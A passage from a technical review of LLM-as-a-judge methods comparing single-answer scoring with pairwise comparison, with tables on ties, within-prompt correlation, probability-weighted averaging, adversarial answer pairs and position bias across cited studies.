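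| Test set | Scoring | Comparing | Scoring, with reference | Comparing, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | 77.8% | 83.1% | 82.7% | 86.8% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 65.0% | 61.7% | 71.7% | 74.9% |
| MT-Bench | 68.4% | 74.6% | 73.1% | 76.7% |
| InstruSum (summaries) | 60.8% | 70.2% | 67.4% | 74.5% |
| HREF (instructions) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.1% | 82.7% |
| Average | 67.8% | 72.3% | 73.6% | 79.1% |

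Comparing two answers is 4.5 points more accurate than scoring them singly when the judge has no reference answer, and 5.5 points more accurate when it has one. A reference therefore doesn't substitute for seeing a second answer. It matters about as much as the format, though, because scoring with a reference is more accurate than comparing without one. Someone who has to score single answers can make up the lost accuracy by supplying good references.

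The exception is LLMBar's deceptive adversarial pairs, on which scoring leads by 3.3 points without a reference.

Closed models show a similar gap. GPT-4o was 86.9% accurate at comparing answers with the basic prompt, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 averaged 80.0% at scoring them. These figures aren't exactly matched, because the scoring average includes GPT-4.1. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a larger gap for GPT-5, of 20 points with ties counted as half right.

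The pattern extends beyond grading answers. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had open models estimate how hard medical exam questions are. Comparisons between questions predicted real difficulty better than direct ratings did. Part of the advantage may come from the larger number of judgments, since each question was compared several times.

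### A study that finds no gap

Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 open models as judges of replies that challenge hateful posts in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*. Each model judged four qualities, such as coherence and aggressiveness, with three kinds of prompt, for 144 combinations in total. They turned each model's scores into preferences, counting equal scores as ties, and measured both scoring and pairwise comparison against expert judgments on the same pairs. The two formats did not differ significantly, either for two replies to the same post (*p* = 0.073) or for replies to different posts (*p* = 0.188).

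Some models agreed with the experts much more when they scored replies than when they compared them. On the coherence of replies to the same post, Qwen2.5 72B had a kappa of 0.353 with the experts from its scores and 0.245 from its direct comparisons, a statistically significant difference. For Mixtral 8x7B with examples in the prompt, the figures were 0.343 and 0.074. But four of the 12 models gave every reply a 1 in nearly all of their tests, which made every pair a tie and kappa zero. The overall result therefore averages some models that scored well with others that gave no usable scores.

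Two features of the test favour scoring. First, the experts scored each reply instead of comparing replies, and Alali and colleagues derived the correct preferences from those scores, so a scoring judge was doing the same task as the experts. Second, about half of the pairs of replies to the same post were ties according to the experts. A scoring judge produced a tie whenever it gave two replies the same score, while a comparing judge could declare a tie but had to decide how large a difference should count. Agreement was low in both formats, which makes any difference between them harder to detect.

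The many ties may be the more important of the two. The Prometheus 2 test left out pairs that people had called a draw, which gave an advantage to a format that nearly always names a winner. Real pairs are often closer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judge answers in both formats and found that their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The same models still picked winners when they compared the answers. On many questions with almost no difference in score, the verdict often changed when they judged the pair again. Comparing is more accurate when one answer is better, but a verdict alone doesn't show whether one is.

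## Why can a model's scores look right and still not pick the better answer?

A judge's scores can correlate well with the reference scores and still fail to show which of two answers is better. One cause is ties. If two answers both get a 4, the scores don't show which is better. The other cause is that some prompts are harder than others. A judge that gives high scores to every answer to an easy prompt and low scores to every answer to a hard one will correlate well overall, even if its scores don't distinguish better from worse answers to the same prompt. Landesberg measured both effects in GPT-5.

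### Three ways to count a tie

Accuracy on pairs depends on what a tie is worth. Let *t* be the share of pairs that tie and *a* the accuracy on the remaining pairs. There are three common rules:

- Ties count as errors, so accuracy is (1 − *t*)*a*.
- Ties count as half right, so accuracy is (1 − *t*)*a* + *t*/2.
- Ties are left out, so accuracy is just *a*.

The first rule measures how often the scores alone identify the better answer, and it produces the large gaps in the Prometheus 2 paper. The second gives the accuracy a user can expect if they settle each tie with a coin toss. The third measures how often the higher-scored answer is the better one when the scores differ.

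Landesberg's test shows how much the rule matters. GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 without explaining its scores. It also compared 7,000 pairs of those answers directly, with the option of declaring a tie. Its scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs and agreed with the reference on 75.2% of the rest. In the direct comparisons, it declared ties on 3.9% of the pairs and agreed with the reference on 81.1% of the rest. The table gives the accuracy under each rule.

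| Rule | Scoring | Comparing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties as errors | 30.2% | 77.9% | 48 points |
| Ties as half right | 60.1% | 79.9% | 20 points |
| Ties left out | 75.2% | 81.1% | 6 points |

(The paper's own half-right figures are 60.5% and 80.6%. The small difference may come from pairs on which the reference scores themselves tied.)

The same judgments thus support a gap of 48 points or of 6. The smallest figure is the most misleading because it leaves out ties, and a judge tends to give equal scores to answers that are close in quality. Scoring accuracy is then based on about 2,800 mostly easier pairs, compared with about 6,700 for pairwise accuracy, which still includes nearly all the close ones.

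GPT-5's scores tied on 3,662 pairs for which the reference had a preference. When it compared those answers directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time and was right on 78.5%. Its overall accuracy when comparing was 81.1%, so it must have done better on the pairs its scores had separated, probably between 82% and 85%. In that range, comparing would lead scoring by 7 to 10 points on the separated pairs, rather than 6.

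All of these figures somewhat overstate the judge's accuracy, because 500 of the pairs compare a normal answer with a deliberately unhelpful one. If GPT-5 scored the better answer higher in all 500, it did so in only about 70% of the other pairs where its two scores differed.

The choice of rule already mattered in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 both compare and score chatbots' answers and checked the results against people's votes. People could vote for a tie, so a tie was sometimes the correct answer.

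| Votes | GPT-4 comparing | GPT-4 scoring |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, first turn, with ties | 66% | 60% |
| MT-Bench, first turn, without ties | 85% | 85% |
| Chatbot Arena, with ties | 64% | 60% |
| Chatbot Arena, without ties | 87% | 85% |

With ties excluded, comparing and scoring both reach 85% on MT-Bench, but that figure covers 64% of the votes for comparing and only 58% for scoring. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that scoring produced more ties and was sometimes slightly worse, but they chose it for MT-Bench because it needs fewer calls when there are many chatbots to rank. That choice is easier to defend for ranking chatbots than for picking an answer, because each chatbot's result is an average over 160 scores and a tie on one question hardly affects it.

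### Correlation that comes from the prompts

In a hypothetical example of the second cause, a person and a judge both score two answers to a simple request for an email and two to a difficult tax question.

| Answer | Human | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Email, answer 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Email, answer 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Tax question, answer 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tax question, answer 2 | 1 | 2 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.8, which would be an excellent result for a judge, yet the judge scores the wrong answer higher both times. The correlation is high only because the judge correctly scores the tax answers below the emails, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same request.

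Within-prompt correlation removes this effect. Subtract from each score the average for its prompt, do the same for the reference scores, and correlate what is left. With *m* for the judge's score, *h* for the reference score and a bar for the average over one prompt's answers:

*r*_within = Corr(*m* − *m̄*_prompt, *h* − *h̄*_prompt)

In the example, the human deviations are +0.5, −0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, and the judge's are exactly the reverse. The within-prompt correlation is −1.

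Landesberg's main benchmark has 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers. Three are from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them written under different instructions, and the fourth is from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's. The reference scores came with the data, and Landesberg calls them a proxy for true quality, so the 0.27 doesn't directly measure agreement with people.

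Within-prompt correlation matters for best-of-n selection, in which a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, when guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. Landesberg also reports "recovery", the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

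Each term is the average reference score of the chosen answers. If random picks averaged 0.70 and perfect picks 0.80, a judge whose picks averaged 0.72 would have a recovery of 20%. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%.

If quality and the judge's errors both follow a bell curve and no scores tie, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, *r*_within. An answer that scores one standard deviation above average will then be, on average, *r*_within standard deviations above average in quality, so the top-scoring answer delivers that fraction of the best answer's gain over an average one. By this formula, GPT-5 should have recovered 27%, six points more than it did. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and other departures from these assumptions, but ties also lower the within-prompt correlation itself, so their full effect is probably larger.

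Five other judges scored answers to a sample of 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

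The overall correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, but it still ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does. The within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. Overall correlation may therefore be a reasonable way to choose between judges tested on the same prompts, but it is a poor guide to how well any of them will pick answers, and it can't be carried over from one test set to another.

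A judge's measured performance also depends on the mix of answers in the test set. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at telling the similar answers apart. Feedback Bench, on which Prometheus does well, has this kind of mix by design.

On a set of maths problems, where each answer is either right or wrong, the two correlations were closer, at 0.38 and 0.30. That fits the explanation, because differences between prompts made up only 30% of the variation in correctness.

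Adjusting the scores afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Developers often recalibrate a judge by mapping its scores onto a more realistic scale, so that an 80 might become a 65. Any mapping that keeps higher scores higher leaves the order of the answers unchanged, and it can't separate two answers that both got an 80. Across the five judges, such a mapping improved the overall correlation by about 23% but lowered recovery slightly, by 0.3 points. A version that also used answer length raised recovery by 2.6 points, but agreement on the untied pairs fell by 3.7 points, so the way it broke ties seems to have had little to do with quality.

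### Picking the best of four

Comparing answers should help with best-of-n selection because it produces so few ties. It did help with two answers. On the 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's recovery was 21.1% from scores and 61.2% from comparisons. With four answers, though, the judge needs four calls to score them all and six to compare every pair. Landesberg tested both methods on small sets of prompts and tracked the cost. The table shows recovery.

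| Judge | Prompts | Scoring, four calls | Comparing, six calls | Comparing, four calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Comparing answers did worse than scoring them in every case, and the full set of comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. It is hard to know how far to trust this result, because the paper gives no margins of error and both judges did slightly better with four comparisons than with six, which suggests a good deal of noise. GPT-5's scores recovered 79.8% here but 21.0% in the main benchmark, so the two tests must differ in more than size.

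In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, however, combining GPT-5's available comparisons gave a recovery of 51.3%, while its scores gave 20.7%. But almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory. It is still unclear, even for this judge, whether comparing works better than scoring for choosing among four answers.

### Why a 100-point scale still produces ties

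GPT-5 could choose any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. To test whether coarse scores caused the poor selection, Landesberg rounded them to 20 levels. The tie rate went from 65.1% to 65.2%, and recovery stayed at 20.7%. Landesberg concludes that coarseness isn't the whole explanation, but the scores already took about 20 values before the rounding, so the experiment could hardly have found anything else.

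A simulation in the same paper held the judge's underlying errors constant and found recovery of 57.6% for continuous scores, 54.9% for 20 levels, 51.1% for 10 and 40.8% for 5. Twenty levels would therefore be nearly as good as a continuous scale if the judge spread its scores over them. If it used all 20 equally often, two unrelated answers would tie only 5% of the time, so GPT-5's ties must come largely from repeating the same few scores. The drop at five levels is a concern for Prometheus, which uses a five-level scale.

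*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a longer scale helps. Twelve judges, including Prometheus 2 7B, scored pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts without a reference answer, once from 1 to 5 and once from 1 to 10. The answer GPT-4 preferred counted as the better one. The judges scored generously, and some large ones gave even the worse answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10.

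On the five-point scale, Prometheus 2 was right on 20.6% of the pairs if ties count as errors and on 80.9% if they count as correct. It therefore gave both answers the same score in 60.3% of the pairs and was wrong on 19.1%. The table gives results calculated this way for five of the judges, and the last two columns count ties as half right.

| Judge | Ties, 1 to 5 | Ties, 1 to 10 | Accuracy, 1 to 5 | Accuracy, 1 to 10 |
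|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% | 71.4% | 74.8% |
| Selene 70B | 43.8% | 34.0% | 71.9% | 73.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 62.2% | 39.7% | 60.5% | 62.6% |
| Selene Mini 8B | 58.9% | 45.0% | 52.8% | 52.7% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 60.3% | 30.7% | 50.8% | 50.0% |

The longer scale halved Prometheus 2's ties without making it any more accurate. It separated more answers, but it was wrong as often as it was right. Llama 70B gained three points. A finer scale seems to help only a judge that has noticed a difference and lacks a score to express it. (Prometheus 2 did better in another of the paper's tests on data from the same source, with 62% on the ten-point scale, so its ability to choose between these answers may not be quite as poor as the table suggests.)

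Checklists get finer scores in a different way, by adding up many small verdicts.

### Averaging over score probabilities

Before a judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Normally only one of them survives, either the likeliest or one drawn at random. Averaging keeps the rest of the information:

average score = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*)

Here *p*(*k*) is the probability of score *k*, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the scores add up to 1.

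Suppose a judge gives answer A a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. It gives answer B a 4 with probability 0.8 and a 5 with probability 0.2. The answers tie at 4 if we use the most likely score, but A wins by 4.4 to 4.2 if we use the average.

If the judge draws one score for each answer, A wins when it gets a 5 and B gets a 4, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. B wins with a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the remaining 56% of draws are ties. If A really is better, the judge's expected accuracy is 32% when ties count as errors and 60% when they count as half right. Drawing again until one answer wins, as Kim and colleagues did in the first Prometheus paper, picks A 0.32/0.44 = 73% of the time, while comparing the average scores picks A every time.

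The average is only as good as the probabilities, of course. If B were the better answer, it would be wrong every time.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested averaging with four judges on a nine-point scale. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench, counting ties as half right. The last column gives each judge's best result when it saw both answers together, whether it named a winner or scored both.

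| Judge | Likeliest score, after reasons | Average, after reasons | Likeliest score, no reasons | Average, no reasons | Best with both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% | 76.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% | 71.0% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% | 71.0% |

For the three small judges, averaged scores without written reasons beat every form of comparison. GPT-4o still did better when comparing answers than when scoring them, but averaging its scores reduced the gap from 6.5 points to 2.5. On MT-Bench's human verdicts, comparison worked better for every judge except Prometheus 2, whose averaged scores led by less than a point.

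Most of the benefit of averaging comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the averages were right on 72% of those, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A 22-point gain on 17% of the pairs should add nearly four points overall, which is close to the full improvement from 84.0% to 88.0%. Using a 99-point scale instead of averaging didn't help. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often on that scale, and their accuracy fell to 81.7%.

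Averaging over possible scores helps little after written feedback, because once Prometheus has stated a score in its feedback, nearly all the probability is on that score. This is probably why averaging added only 0.3 points for Prometheus 2 when it gave reasons first, compared with 9.2 points when it gave none. GPT-4o's probabilities were also much more concentrated after it had written its reasons. Users who want Prometheus 2 to choose between answers may have to give up the feedback, which is much of the reason to use the model.

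Girrbach and colleagues had less success. Averaging raised mean accuracy over ten pairwise tests by four to six points for Phi-4, Llama 70B and Selene 70B, but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. It failed completely for Prometheus 2, which did not follow the instruction to output only a rating. The two papers' results for Prometheus 2 may differ because they used the probabilities differently. Wang, Zhang and Choi rescaled the probabilities of the nine scores to add up to 1, which gives a usable average even when the model is more likely to write something other than a score.

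For models that fail in this way, Girrbach and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate an answer's quality from the judge's internal activity. With Prometheus 2, the classifier reached 73%, compared with 66% for the model's written scores on the ten-point scale.

### Do averaged scores agree with comparisons?

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's scores contradict its own pairwise comparisons. They count any mismatch as a conflict, including when the judge gives two answers the same score but picks a winner when comparing them. Their method asks the judge for scores on a 100-point scale, averages them weighted by their probabilities, and converts the result back to a five-point scale. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, conflicts fell from 23.32% of pairs to 14.89%.

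The paper also tests each change on its own.

| Share of conflicts | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point scores | 29.73% | 23.32% | 24.35% | 27.95% |
| Averaging only | 26.10% | 17.08% | 24.03% | 25.50% |
| 100-point scale only | 24.54% | 17.94% | 22.10% | 24.01% |
| Both | 23.75% | 14.89% | – | 22.60% |

Each change reduced conflicts for all four judges, and using both reduced them further for the three judges with a combined result. The finer scale helped more than averaging for every judge except Llama 3.1 70B, for which averaging helped slightly more.

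Fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean better judgments, since a judge can make the same mistake in both formats. TrustJudge improved accuracy much less than it reduced conflicts. Llama 3.1 70B's new scores were closer to the human-checked scores than its old ones were in 51.8% of cases on the five-point scale and 54.5% on the 100-point scale.

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that averaging can make up for not comparing. Five open models judged how much fear of immigration people expressed in a survey, how negative campaign advertisements were, and how much members of Congress grandstanded in hearings. People had compared the texts in pairs, and a statistical model turned their choices into a reference score for each text.

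Plain scores from 1 to 9 clustered on a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Comparisons produced better measurements than plain scores, but averaged scores did at least as well as comparisons. The table gives Spearman correlations for Qwen2.5 72B with five examples in the prompt.

| Texts | Correlation, comparing | Correlation, averaged scores | Pair accuracy, comparing | Pair accuracy, averaged scores |
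|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 77% | 77% |
| Negative advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 81% | 81% |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 67% | 67% |

The two formats predicted people's choices equally well, and the averaged scores ranked the texts slightly better. Scoring also needs far fewer model calls, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. But this task is easier for a scoring judge than choosing between two chatbots' answers. Each judgment concerned one quality, such as negativity, and the texts varied widely, whereas two answers to the same prompt may differ in several small ways.

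Averaging is most limited with large models. Llama 3.3 70B assigned so much probability to its most likely score that the averages were almost as bunched as the plain scores. It still put the advertisements in nearly the right order, but the distances between them were wrong. That may be enough for a researcher who only needs a ranking, but not for one who wants to know how much more negative one advertisement is than another.

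Access to probabilities can also be a problem, because many closed models return few or none. GPT-4o returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and for more than 90% of the texts at least one of the nine scores was not among them. A missing score must have a low probability, so leaving it out may not change the average much, and Licht and colleagues did get comparable results from GPT-4o.

### Scoring the same answer several times

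A user who can't see the probabilities can estimate the average by scoring an answer several times. This also works for judges that write feedback. Each run may criticize the answer differently, so the average covers several assessments instead of one. Scores often change between runs. When Girrbach and colleagues had each judge score every answer ten times, Prometheus 2's individual scores matched its most common score for that answer only 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 70% to 80% for the steadiest judges.

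*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested repeated scoring on 1,753 prompts from RewardBench v2. Each prompt has one good answer and three worse ones, and the judge succeeds only if the good answer gets the highest score outright. With one score per answer, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 71.7% of the prompts and tied on 20.4%. Averaging eight scores per answer raised its success rate to 81.5% and reduced ties to 4.5%.

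Much of that improvement comes from counting ties as errors. If every tie were between the good answer and one other, breaking ties at random would raise the two results to 81.9% and 83.8%, and the gain would shrink from ten points to two. Some ties will have involved only bad answers, so the real gain is between two and ten points.

Smaller models gained more from extra scores. Using eight scores instead of one raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 mini from 64.8% to 79.2% and of GPT-5.4 nano from 52.3% to 71.4%. The mini model with eight scores cost 1.2 times as much as the full model with one, and was far more accurate. Three scores gave most of the benefit. One sentence telling the judge what to look for, such as valid mathematical reasoning, added another two points for both the full and mini models at almost no cost.

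Landesberg found a much smaller benefit. On 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts, at least two answers tied for GPT-5's top score 99% of the time. Averaging five scores reduced this to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, because the averages broke ties only slightly more accurately than chance. These answers came from similar models and probably differed less in quality than the good and bad answers in RewardBench v2, so repeated scoring had smaller differences to detect.

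Scoring each of four answers five times takes 20 calls. Landesberg also simulated a method that scores each answer once, then rescores only the top two if their scores are close. It reached 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls.

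## When does comparing two answers mislead the judge?

Comparing two answers can mislead a judge when the most noticeable difference between them has little to do with quality, such as length, a confident tone, or which answer comes first. On pairs that exploit this weakness, judges are often more accurate when they score each answer separately. Stronger models are less swayed by polish, but even they sometimes change their verdict when two similar answers swap places.

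### A polished answer that ignores the instruction

Suppose a user asks for an email requesting Friday off, in no more than two sentences. One draft has four well-written paragraphs that give a reason and a plan for covering the work. The other reads "Dear Ms Lee, may I take this Friday off? Kind regards, Alex". Only the short draft follows the instruction. A judge that scores the long draft alone has little besides the instruction to compare it with, so it should notice that the draft exceeds the limit. A judge that compares the two drafts also sees that the long one is warmer and more thorough, and may choose it for that reason.

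A judge that favors polish over quality can still agree closely with human preferences, because the better answer in ordinary test pairs is often also the more polished one. Polish may also sway the people who label the pairs. To tell whether a judge rewards quality or polish, testers need pairs in which the more polished answer is worse.

### The Comparative Trap

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested judges on ordinary and adversarial pairs of answers. The ordinary set has 1,131 human judgments of first-turn answers from MT-Bench, with ties allowed. The adversarial set has 319 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't follow it. Most of the deceptive answers respond well to a slightly different instruction. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

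| Judge | Ordinary, scoring | Ordinary, comparing | Adversarial, scoring | Adversarial, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

All four judges were more accurate on the ordinary pairs when they compared the two answers, and more accurate on the adversarial pairs when they scored each answer separately. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the adversarial pairs, it did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the deceptive answers must have swayed its choices. But the advantage of scoring shrinks from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, and those 2 points amount to only six pairs.

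Prometheus 2 7B also does worse when comparing. It was right on 39.2% of the adversarial pairs when it compared the two answers and 48.9% when it scored each one separately, so scoring only raised its accuracy to about the level of guessing.

Ties could have caused the reversal, because the judges gave whole-number scores on MT-Bench, but on LLMBar they gave probability-weighted averages, which rarely tie. Jeong and colleagues therefore also used averaged scores on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench. Comparing answers was still more accurate than scoring them separately for all four judges, by 4 to 12 points, so the kind of pair seems to matter.

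Llama 3.1 8B doesn't fit the pattern. On both sets, it was about 13 points more accurate when scoring answers than when comparing them. Its adversarial results are doubtful, though, because the paper gives its accuracy at comparing as 48.6% in one table and 61.4% in another. The second figure is also its accuracy at scoring.

### Analysing each answer before comparing

Jeong and colleagues also asked judges to list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 of the explanations that led to a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but still chose it.

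One instruction was to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The first answer lists many applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the second describes a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room. People preferred the second answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the list when it compared the two, and praised its breadth. When it assessed the list separately, it noted that the instruction was to give a single example.

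The team's remedy, PrePair, uses this by having the judge analyse each answer in a separate call. In a third call, the judge reads both analyses and picks a winner. The table shows accuracy on the adversarial pairs.

| Judge | Comparing | Comparing, with reasons first | PrePair | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 31.7% | 54.2% | 52.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8% | 41.1% | 53.6% | – |
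| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 63.0% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 77.7% | 77.1% | 80.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 83.1% | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 39.2% | – | 48.6% | 48.9% |

Judges were usually less accurate at comparing answers when they wrote their reasons first, while PrePair made every judge more accurate. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 24.48%, which is about 11 percentage points. GPT-4o judged only one more pair correctly.

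On adversarial pairs, PrePair is no better than plain scoring for most of these judges. Its advantage is that it also works on ordinary pairs, where it was only about a point less accurate than plain comparison. It seems to help weaker judges because it analyzes each answer separately. When GPT-3.5 Turbo saw both answers in one prompt and explained each in turn, its accuracy was only 37.6%. GPT-4o did equally well whether it analyzed the answers separately or in one prompt.

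Analyzing each answer separately before comparing them takes three calls per pair instead of one. A developer who ranks many answers can reuse the analyses, so comparing every pair among ten answers takes 10 analyses and 45 comparisons.

### Planting a more confident tone

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, and told it not to correct any mistakes. Judges switched their preference to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers again, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately.

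These switches aren't necessarily errors, since a more confident answer may also be better written. The scores may have been stable only because they barely change from one answer to another. A second experiment addresses both objections. Its prompts contain formatting rules that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs, and the judges had to assess only whether an answer followed them. If both answers followed every rule, the correct verdict was a tie, whatever their tone.

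The table gives the share of preferences that switched in the MT-Bench experiment, averaged over the three styles, and the share of ties between equally good answers in the formatting experiment.

| Judge | Switches, scoring | Switches, comparing | Correct ties, scoring | Correct ties, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
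| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The judges could declare a tie when comparing answers, but they almost never did. Tripathi and colleagues then made one answer break one, two or three of the rules and gave that answer an assertive tone. The two larger judges became much less accurate at comparing, especially when the answer broke only one or two rules, but their scoring accuracy hardly changed. Their scores must therefore have depended on the broken rules, so insensitivity alone can't explain why the scores were stable.

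This weakness could distort leaderboards. Three of the weakest chatbots rose considerably in a ranking based on comparisons after their answers were rewritten in an assertive tone. Rankings based on scores moved less.

All four judges date from 2024, and the larger ones switched about as often as the smaller ones. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for longer answers in cheap models but none in frontier ones.

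The language of an answer can also sway a comparison. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had seven judges choose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, the judges mostly leaned towards the English answer. When it was in the other language, M-Prometheus 14B almost always leaned towards that language, while Prometheus 2 8x7B's preference varied by language. Scoring answers separately doesn't avoid this problem, because earlier studies cited by Zhou and colleagues found that judges also give lower scores to answers in less widely used languages.

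### Position bias and asking twice

Position bias is the effect of the answers' order on the judge's verdict. *Reliability without Validity* measures it by showing the judge every pair in both orders and calculating how far the first position's share of wins is from 50%. The bias ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Frontier and reasoning models were generally less biased than small, cheap ones.

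Users also can't simply correct for a preference for the first answer, because the direction of the bias varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on summaries depended on the order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these, and whichever came first in only one. The direction can even change with the task. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) looked at pairs on which GPT-5.4 mini gave inconsistent verdicts when the order was swapped. It favoured the first text in 97% of these cases when judging how easy school texts were to read, and the second in 97% when judging student essays.

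The usual precaution is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does. This stops position from deciding the winner, but it leaves some pairs without a winner. It also doubles the number of calls. Comparing every pair among *n* answers in both orders takes *n*(*n* − 1) calls, or 90 for ten answers, while scoring each answer once takes *n*.

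Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, used this procedure on 650 questions with six answers each, so each judge made 19,500 judgments. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version. The table shows the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted.

| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
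|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | – | 59.2% |
| Mistral 7B, untrained | – | 76.5% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Training made Prometheus 2 more consistent than Mistral 7B, its starting model, but it still contradicted itself on 59% of answer pairs when their order was swapped. A judge that picked A or B at random would do so on only half of the pairs. Since Prometheus 2 learned to choose A or B and not to declare ties, the higher rate suggests that position often mattered more than the answers did.

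The human figures in the last row aren't directly comparable to the others because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people. These figures therefore include ordinary disagreement between people as well as any effect of position.

Single-answer scoring also has an order effect, because a rubric must list the scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studies this form of position bias and proposes showing the rubric in several orders, so that each score appears equally often in each place. For a five-point rubric, this takes ten calls per answer, which removes much of scoring's efficiency advantage over pairwise comparison.

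### Picking a winner between near-equal answers

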